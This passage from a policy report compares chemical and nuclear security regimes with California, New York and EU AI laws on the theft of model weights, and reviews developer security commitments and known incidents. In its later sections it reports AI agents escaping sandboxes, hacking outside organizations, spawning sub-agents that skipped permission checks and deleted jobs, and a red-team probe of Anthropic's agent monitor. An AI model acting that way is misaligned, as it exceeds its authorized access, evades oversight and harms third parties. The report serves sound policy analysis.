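The comparison assumes that security in the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without the lapse. A researcher could partly test this by checking whether it changed by similar amounts in the years before 2023. Coyle considers the port rules less strict about chemicals than CFATS was, while GAO had found a port counterpart for all 18 CFATS standards, but neither point would invalidate the comparison, because the two groups do not need to start out equally secure.

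The study would need:

1. **Lists of sites in both groups**, with their size, chemicals and quantities, to compare like with like. The list of former high-risk facilities still exists, since GAO used it to choose companies.
2. **The same measure of security at both kinds of site, before and after the lapse.** For the earlier period, that means matching CISA's inspection records with the Coast Guard's. For the later one, somebody would have to visit former CFATS sites, which are free to refuse. The sites that agreed would probably be the better ones.
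3. **Records of thefts, break-ins and missing chemicals** from a source that did not change in 2023, such as the police or insurers. The incident reports that companies sent to DHS would mislead, because the duty to send them ended with the program. Reports would have fallen even if thefts had doubled.
4. **The owner of each site.** A company with both kinds of site may run them to one standard, which would hide some of the effect.

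A researcher would also have to inspect about 700 randomly chosen sites in each group in 2022, and another 700 in each group in 2024, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect in the table at the usual 5% significance level. Inspecting the same sites in both years would reduce the number needed, but there still may not be enough comparable port sites. Thefts are much rarer than security gaps, so a study of thefts would need more sites or more years.

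Displacement could also distort the theft figures. If thieves switched from ports to the sites that had lost their inspectors, thefts would fall at the ports and rise at those sites, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate how much the lapse had increased theft nationwide.

The poor state of CISA's records makes the full study difficult now, but a simpler one may still be possible. Many companies probably have copies of their approved plans. If they agreed, an auditor could visit a sample of sites with the old plans and count the measures that still work. This would test Paul's prediction that "nothing's going to change", but without the ports for comparison, it could not show that the lapse had caused any decline.

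### The break-in at CISA

CISA still held the companies' surveys and plans after its power to demand them had ended. In January 2024 an intruder broke into an Ivanti device connected to the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the online system through which companies had filed these documents. The intruder installed a web shell, a program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on January 26 and took the system offline.

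That June, CISA (2024) wrote to companies that had submitted information between June 2007 and July 2023. It warned them that the intruder might have had access to surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and the personal details of vetted staff. CISA found no sign that anyone had copied the data or got beyond the Ivanti device. It had encrypted the files, and the intruder could not have reached the keys with that kind of access.

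The number of people and companies potentially affected still made this a "major incident" under federal law, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA did not say who was responsible. It had no addresses for the people it had vetted, so it asked their employers to warn them voluntarily.

A regulator that requires security plans and collects them can create a new target, which may be worth more to an attacker than any single site. A thief normally has to visit a warehouse to find its weak points, but a readable copy of CISA's files would have described the chemicals, weaknesses and defenses of thousands of sites.

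Some of this risk is unavoidable because a regulator has to read a bad plan before rejecting it. To reduce the risk, inspectors could read the most sensitive parts at the site, or the regulator could move approved plans to computers with no outside connection, as the NRC normally requires of its licensees. The regulator could also delete plans it no longer needs, although in early 2024 CISA still hoped that Congress would revive the program. The encryption seems to have worked, so the break-in is evidence that such a store attracts intruders, or is at least exposed to them, but not that plans leaked.

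### Attempts to bring the program back

In June 2024 Representative Laurel Lee, who had sponsored the 2023 bill, tried to attach a two-year extension to the annual defense bill. The American Chemistry Council and several trade groups and unions urged House leaders to support the amendment. The House Rules Committee blocked it from getting a floor vote, HSToday reported.

Paul became chairman of the Senate homeland security committee in January 2025, and Coyle, who writes Chemical Facility Security News, declared the program dead. Coyle proposed that Congress formally authorize ChemLock instead and give participating companies some protection from lawsuits after a terrorist attack. Participation would stay voluntary, which might make the idea acceptable to Paul.

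The chemical industry kept asking Congress to restore CFATS. Jahn (2025), head of the American Chemistry Council, made this request in *America Can't Afford Chemical Security Gaps* but did not point to a pending bill that would do so. Congress had still not revived the program when GAO reported in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul still chaired the committee that October and was insisting on a provision about speech as a condition of the long-term renewal of another security measure, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

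Even with a new law, the program could no longer restart quickly. In 2023, Congress could have restarted it quickly by changing only its expiration date, because the inspectors were still in their jobs and the facility surveys were up to date. CISA would now have to hire and train most of its chemical security staff again and ask tens of thousands of facilities which chemicals they hold.

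## What AI laws require developers to do about weight theft

In September 2025, two years after CFATS lapsed, California enacted a law that requires large AI developers to write a plan and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes a security duty. All three address the theft of model weights, but they differ greatly in detail.

### California: publish a plan and keep to it

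California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue could therefore own a model worth stealing without having to write a plan to protect it.

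A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, from testing for dangerous abilities to internal governance. One is the use of cybersecurity practices to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

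That clause is the only one in the act about how to protect weights. It does not specify which measures to use, which attackers to defend against, or what level of protection to reach. Unlike CFATS, it does not require the developer to list its weaknesses.

The act doesn't define "unreleased" either. The word could mean weights that the public cannot download, or the weights of a model that is not yet on sale. The first reading seems better, because "unreleased" describes the weights, not the model. On the second reading, a developer could stop describing how it protects a model's weights on the day the model went on sale.

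The act's requirements on "catastrophic risk" may reach a little further. The framework must cover how the developer mitigates such risk, which includes a foreseeable risk that the developer's "storage" of a model will contribute to a disaster. To qualify, the disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because the model gave expert help with a biological weapon. A developer that thinks a thief could use its model this way should arguably treat theft as a catastrophic risk.

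The state enforces whatever the developer wrote in its framework, so a developer has a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises that two managers will approve every copy of its weights, and another promises "appropriate access controls". If each lets an engineer copy the weights without anyone's approval, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the second may not have.

Publishing the frameworks lets customers and journalists compare them. But a developer may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, which would likely include details of weight security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The act does not require it to send that text to the state.

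A developer can also change its framework without permission, even to weaken it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A nuclear licensee would need a license amendment to weaken its security plan.

Two provisions strengthen the framework. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents are also protected from retaliation if they report violations to the state attorney general. Security staff may notice violations long before outsiders do, as a guard at Peach Bottom did.

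The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Earlier versions of the California bill were tougher. One required outside auditors to check every year, from 2030, whether developers complied with their own protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final text drops this audit and only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess risks and mitigations. A later analysis for the California Legislature also lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

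### New York: from "reasonable" protections to California's clause

The New York legislature first passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to implement a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that, if successfully implemented, would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm from unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors".

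So the plan had to meet a loose standard. A court could have found a developer's protections unreasonable even if the developer had carried out every one of them. The attorney general could also ask to see the protocol with almost nothing redacted. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In the first version, the duty to have a protocol began when a developer deployed a model, and the definition of "deploy" excluded training and testing. A developer would not have needed a protocol during a finished model's final tests, when a thief could already copy it.

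In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) described this version as better than California's. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that requiring reasonable protections gives the public recourse against companies that fail to provide them. ARI also wants federal agencies to have the power to set standards and enforce them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT. This was a fair criticism of the word "reasonable", because a developer could not know in advance how much security would satisfy a court. Lawmakers removed the standard rather than specify which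 attackers developers had to defend against or which measures they had to take.

The replacement, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's clause on unreleased weights word for word. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which is slightly more demanding than California's "approaches". The maximum penalty falls to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

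New York did add a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act. Large developers will share the office's costs, and they may not develop or run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers their ownership, addresses and contacts, but not their security measures.

The office can also make rules, and the act specifically lets it consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The office could then eventually read what developers protect and how. It is less clear whether it could reject a weak framework, because the act gives it power to implement the act's provisions, and none of them sets a minimum for security.

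### The European Union: name the attacker

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The chairs who drafted the security rules nevertheless assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on the same site.

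"Adequate" is as vague as New York's "reasonable", but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes it somewhat more specific by setting out what companies that sign it commit to do. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

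A signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defenses should stop. It may choose to add attackers, but it must include two kinds that the code defines:

- **Outside groups that do not work for a state.** They are comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the developer.
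- **Insiders.** These include disgruntled employees, senior managers and spies who have got themselves hired. They also include AI models that try to copy themselves out.

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This incident makes the previous example less speculative than it may have looked in 2025.

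This is the closest any of the AI laws comes to a design basis threat. The code's numbers are public, unlike the NRC's, but attackers can't tell how far a particular developer exceeds them.

A signatory must also cover "other expected threat actors", taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. Foreign intelligence services are not explicitly mentioned. If a foreign government would obviously want a model, the signatory would find it hard to argue that it expects no government to attack. But the signatory makes that judgment first, and including governments in its security goal would commit it to much more expensive security.

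The code then lists measures for meeting the goal. A signatory should, for example:

- keep a register of every device that holds weights, with an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged one;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into memory that does not keep them;
- let only the staff who need it into data centers, and search the sites for unauthorized people and devices;
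- limit how much data the interfaces to the weights can send out;
- run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights, or who manage access to them;
- test the integrity of its staff periodically.

A signatory can replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The code therefore combines a security plan, a partial description of the attacker to defend against, and a set of default measures.

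Some of the code's defaults give companies discretion. Signatories must do "frequent red-teaming", in which testers attack the company's systems to find gaps, but only "as appropriate". The code also calls for independent outside reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate, but the company decides whether it is.

Any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download is also exempt. The logic is that a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. Developers can therefore drop these protections for older models as open ones overtake them. The exemption will be hard to apply to a model that is weaker than an open one in general but stronger at something dangerous, because it includes no method for comparing them.

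### When a developer has to report a theft

Under SB 53, unauthorized access to model weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not qualify. New York's amended text uses the same definition. The original version counted weight theft as an incident even if it caused no injury, provided it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

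| Rule | Nobody hurt yet | Someone injured as a result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | Within 15 days |
| New York, first version | Within 72 hours, if the theft shows a greater risk of critical harm | The same |
| New York, as amended | No report | Within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |

Both state laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident, so it probably doesn't cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

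This threshold is odd because a warning is most useful before anyone has misused the stolen copy, when the authorities can still look for the thief. After an injury, the developer may never learn that its model contributed. Theft reports would also be the most direct evidence of whether security plans work, but under the two state laws the governments might not receive them.

California and New York may have wanted to avoid receiving too many reports about minor intrusions. The first version of New York's law avoided this by requiring a report only when there was evidence of increased risk, and the copying of a frontier model would probably count as such evidence.

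### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and fine providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An amendment postponed the act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but not these powers.

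For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million, so ignoring the rules could cost it much more than in California. The European Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

The European Commission plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, which *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its first tool of choice. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. DHS described its work with chemical companies in similar terms. The Next Web counts 36 people in the responsible Commission unit, which also has to deal with many risks besides theft.

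A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of adopting or updating it. By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must normally also provide a security report. This report covers its Security Goal, its measures and how they meet the goal, including any outside security reviews. The AI Office doesn't approve these documents in advance.

Developers can be fined for violating the AI Act, but not for breaking the code itself. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. A signatory whose weights were stolen could argue that it had taken every measure the code lists, and the AI Office could still conclude that its protection was inadequate.

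### Six questions about each law

In the European column, the answers on attackers, testing and vetting come from the code, so they describe what signatories have agreed to do.

| Question | California SB 53 | New York, first version (replaced) | New York, as amended (from 2027) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an attacker specified? | No | Only "sophisticated actors" | No | Partly: insiders, about ten professionals with up to €1 million, and others the developer expects |
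| Must a regulator approve the plan? | No | No, but the state could ask to read it | No, but the new office may require a copy | No, but the AI Office receives it and can require changes |
| Who inspects? | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely; the AI Office can request information and model access |
| Is the defense tested by mock attack? | Not required | Not required | Not required | The developer arranges its own tests, "as appropriate" |
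| Are staff vetted? | Not required | Not required | Not required | Background checks for people with access to unreleased weights |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; loss of market access |

A developer may do much more than the law requires, and one that serves customers in both California and Europe has to satisfy the European rules. For such a company, SB 53 mainly adds duties to publish its commitments and follow them.

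### What Congress might change

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the federal government has relied on other tools. In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) reports that President Trump created a voluntary framework in June 2026 for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models. An export license controls where a company may send its weights but does not specify how the company must protect them from theft.

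The federal government has also tried to displace state laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025, directed agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court. Congress could override state laws directly, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

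Several federal drafts would have overridden state AI laws. One by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed to do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would have overridden state laws while letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

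The direction had changed by December 2026, when Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they would affect weight security in different ways.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a planning mandate. Obernolte introduced it in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, and it would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would restore the audit requirement that California removed from SB 53. But Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor might only be able to compare a developer's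 security with the developer's own plan.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The approval step comes late for preventing theft, because someone can steal the weights while the developer waits for a decision. The regulator could help by making good security a condition of approval, since developers who neglected it would then lose sales.

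The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If their job included security, they could see whether staff followed the security plan day to day. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this liability may not cover harm that a thief deliberately causes with a stolen model. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

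## What is known about how well AI developers protect their weights

None of the AI laws provides for inspectors or mock attackers to test whether someone could steal a developer's weights, so most of the public evidence is what developers say about their own security. The rest comes from a few known thefts, tests of how well AI models can attack computer networks, and outside reviews that mostly cover other subjects.

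### RAND's five levels

Many developers and policymakers discuss weight security in terms that RAND set out in 2024. RAND grades defenses by the strongest attacker they could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
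| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The outside group in the EU's code of practice is almost identical to RAND's SL3 attacker.

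RAND also catalogued 38 ways an attacker could steal model weights. They fall into nine categories, ranging from breaking into computers to recruiting staff, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. RAND estimated which attackers could use each method, as explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A developer could block 37 of these methods and still lose its weights through the remaining one.

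In 2024 RAND considered security level 5 (SL5) out of reach and thought developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. RAND described what each level would require but did not rate any company.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the method to research know-how, which is harder to protect because someone can pass on an idea in a short conversation. It suggests that most frontier developers might already have the measures for the lower levels, but this is an informed guess, since RAND did not inspect the companies.

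### What developers promise

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, last updated its security goals on October 19. By July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that would make its weights and training harder to attack. Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, but it could meet this goal without fixing that link. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had been fixed, because the company redacts parts of the document to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes such goals as targets for publicly grading the company's progress, not as hard commitments.

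Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. Its admission about its own security is credible because a company gains little by making it, but its view of its competitors is weaker evidence because it cannot inspect them.

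Anthropic also lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, the network limits how much data can leave, and holders of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The public version omits caveats about six of the controls and does not identify the six, so readers can't tell, for instance, whether the two-person rule applies to every copy of the weights.

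METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published frameworks. In 2025, four of the other large developers made quite different promises about theft:

| Framework | Promised security |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Recommends about SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A "High" standard for models with high capabilities, with outside audits among the suggested controls |
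| xAI, August 2025 | Enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" |
| Meta, February 2025 | For the most dangerous models, whatever is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

xAI's promise leaves out foreign governments, as Anthropic's does. SL4 would cover most of their operations, but Google DeepMind worded its levels as recommendations. Meta's promise is hard to break, because the company decides what is practicable.

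### Commitments that Anthropic changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version specified the security required at each level of model capability and included a commitment to pause. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic recommends much stronger security than it promises for itself when a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. It recommends that developers of such models have security of roughly SL4, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as its present ones, which are not designed to stop governments.

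The reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped to improve its protections and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. This resembles Kunreuther and Heal's example of two airlines, in which screening bags is worth the cost to one only if the other does it too. The argument has some force for theft, because a thief who fails at one developer can try another with a similar model. It is weaker for a developer whose model is clearly the best, since the thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

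In an earlier change, in May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) records that version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, and calls this a minor revision. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company first applied the standard to a model that same month.

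The revision was minor only if few people counted as sophisticated insiders. The policy defined them as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Critics argued that this could include hundreds of people, some at partner companies, while others read it more narrowly. On either reading, the standard did not cover the threat from some of the people best placed to copy the weights.

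On May 5, 2026, Anthropic also postponed the deadline for the first phase of a study of isolated networks, from May 15 to September 30. It wanted the staff to work on its broader list of improvements, and it had come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built a prototype, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers down, but had done little on the accompanying physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic's published reasons make the postponement easier to judge, but the company was still free to postpone.

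### Known thefts and near misses

In no publicly known case has a thief broken into a leading developer's own systems and stolen the weights of its best model. In the two leaks that RAND cited, according to press reports, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024 had each given copies of a model to outsiders, and someone among the recipients passed one on.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody reached the weights. Anthropic seems to have taken much longer to discover the access than to end it.

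In another incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could act without asking permission, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and staff found out only because the jobs disappeared. An agent that copied a file would not have left such an obvious sign. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or everything that happens on its sensitive computers.

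The best-documented insider case involved trade secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centers. Prosecutors said Ding copied the files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Insiders like Ding are hard to stop because they have legitimate access to the material.

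The public may not have heard about some security breaches at AI developers. In 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Rivals have copied models on a much larger scale without stealing any weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of using large numbers of answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train their own models, eSecurity Planet reported. These campaigns aren't evidence of poor weight security, but they may affect the risk of theft. Anthropic expects stealing its weights to become more attractive by comparison as it blocks this kind of copying and checks its customers more strictly. This is the displacement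 that Bier's model predicts, with a company's weights and its public service as the two targets.

### Attackers now have better tools

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and the models did original security research to get through it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

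Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- **No active defenders.** Nobody watched the network or tried to stop the intruder.
- **Extra access.** A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- **No safeguards.** AISI tested the models without the protections that normally make them refuse such work.

AISI's ranges also begin after the attacker has gained some access to the network, according to an earlier AISI report, so they do not test how hard it is to get in. No one was watching for intruders in the test, whereas a developer with an alert security team might notice one.

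The lack of safeguards is realistic for someone who has stolen a model, or downloaded one with published weights, because that person could remove them. An ordinary customer would still face them. In AISI's 2025 tests, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. The gap had narrowed by AISI's next report, although AISI warned that this could not be used to predict whether models with published weights would match the latest jumps in ability.

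AI models have quickly become better at cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a smaller, weakly defended AISI test network only in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

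Another test found real limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models succeeded at finding new weaknesses in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Models have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, after several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The models had no cyber safeguards, and an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These cases show that such attacks can work outside a simulation,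 but not that they would work against a developer's best-protected computers.

RAND's scale rates attackers mainly by their people, time and money, and AI changes what attackers can do with these resources. A group with $1 million, the budget of RAND's SL3 attacker, could pay for almost 6,000 runs at the median cost in AISI's test. A developer that could stop ten skilled criminals in 2024 may therefore be unable to stop ten who have such a model now, even with equally good defenses. Developers can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses first, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists this among the projects the company was considering. It is unclear whether attackers or developers gain more.

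### What outsiders have tested

The closest thing to a published mock attack on a developer's defenses tested whether an AI model could misbehave unnoticed, rather than whether a thief could take the weights. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to ai.rud.is. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. As at the nuclear plants, an outsider found gaps that the owner had missed.

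METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review did not cover the report's passage on weight security.

Anthropic's policy provides for another outside review about once a year, which will examine whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Like GAO's audits of the chemical program, this review could find a missed step but not an unguarded route to the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic also had a non-binding plan to hire outside experts to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders. The company does not appear to have published any results on weight theft.

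Anthropic has published detailed results on a related subject, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It built an automated system to find ways around them and compared it with people who tried to do the same for a reward. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. A developer can evidently report the outcome of an attack on its defenses without publishing how the attack worked. However, these filters protect only the service that Anthropic runs, and a thief with the weights could run the model without them.

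No outside body appears to have published a test of whether someone could steal a leading developer's weights. AI developers have no public record comparable to the NRC's results from mock attacks on nuclear facilities or GAO's findings on chemical facilities.

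## Which findings carry over to AI developers

The chemical and nuclear regimes protect materials that a thief has to carry away, whereas an AI developer has to protect a file. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons for AI in CFATS, the NRC's rules and several other American security programs. They could not determine which program produced the best security because too little information about the regulated companies is public. A feature of the older regimes is therefore worth copying only if the reason for it also applies to AI developers.

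The six questions about the AI laws have these answers for the older regimes:

| Question | CFATS, until July 2023 | NRC rules for power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules specify an attacker? | No, each facility assessed who might attack it | Yes, but some details are secret and foreign enemies are excluded |
| Must a regulator approve the plan? | Yes, but the company could already have the chemicals on site | Yes, before the plant gets its operating license |
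| Who inspects? | DHS | The NRC |
| Do mock attackers test the defense? | No | Yes, but after 2028 the NRC plans only to watch exercises that licensees run |
| Does anyone vet staff? | Yes, including against the terrorist watchlist | Yes, and many checks continue after hiring |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $41,093 a day, or closure | Fines, or loss of the license |

Under California's law and New York's amended act, the answer to each of the first five questions is "no" or "nobody routinely". Companies that sign the EU's code agree to partial versions of three of the features those questions cover: a specified attacker, tests of their defenses and background checks.

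### Naming the attacker

NRC inspectors can measure a plant's security against an official description of a potential attacker, which CFATS inspectors lacked when judging whether a warehouse's alarm was too weak. AI developers may need such a description too, because they lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

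The likely thieves of AI models include foreign governments. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that developers' internal models will become attractive targets for China. The NRC doesn't require its licensees to defend against foreign enemies, because the military is responsible for stopping them. No equivalent force protects a developer's network from foreign intelligence services, so an AI rule with the same exemption would not cover the most capable thieves.

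Without an exemption, the rule might require security that companies cannot achieve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no company met even SL3, the level that stops criminal syndicates. It suggests that requirements could become stricter over time, with intelligence and security agencies helping companies at SL4 and SL5. IFP, a think tank, proposes a national program to reach SL5.

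A law could combine these ideas with the NRC's division of work. For example, it could set a deadline for developers to be able to withstand a foreign government's routine operations, and make their own government responsible for helping them against top-priority ones.

### Approving the plan first

Mitch and colleagues argue that when a rule lets companies choose their own measures, someone has to review and approve the plans, because companies may otherwise spend too little. Coglianese and Crum, whose 2025 article argues for management-based AI regulation, suggest that approval may be appropriate in fewer cases, such as when an AI tool is already known to leak sensitive information.

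For model weights, approval would have to come before training produces anything worth stealing.

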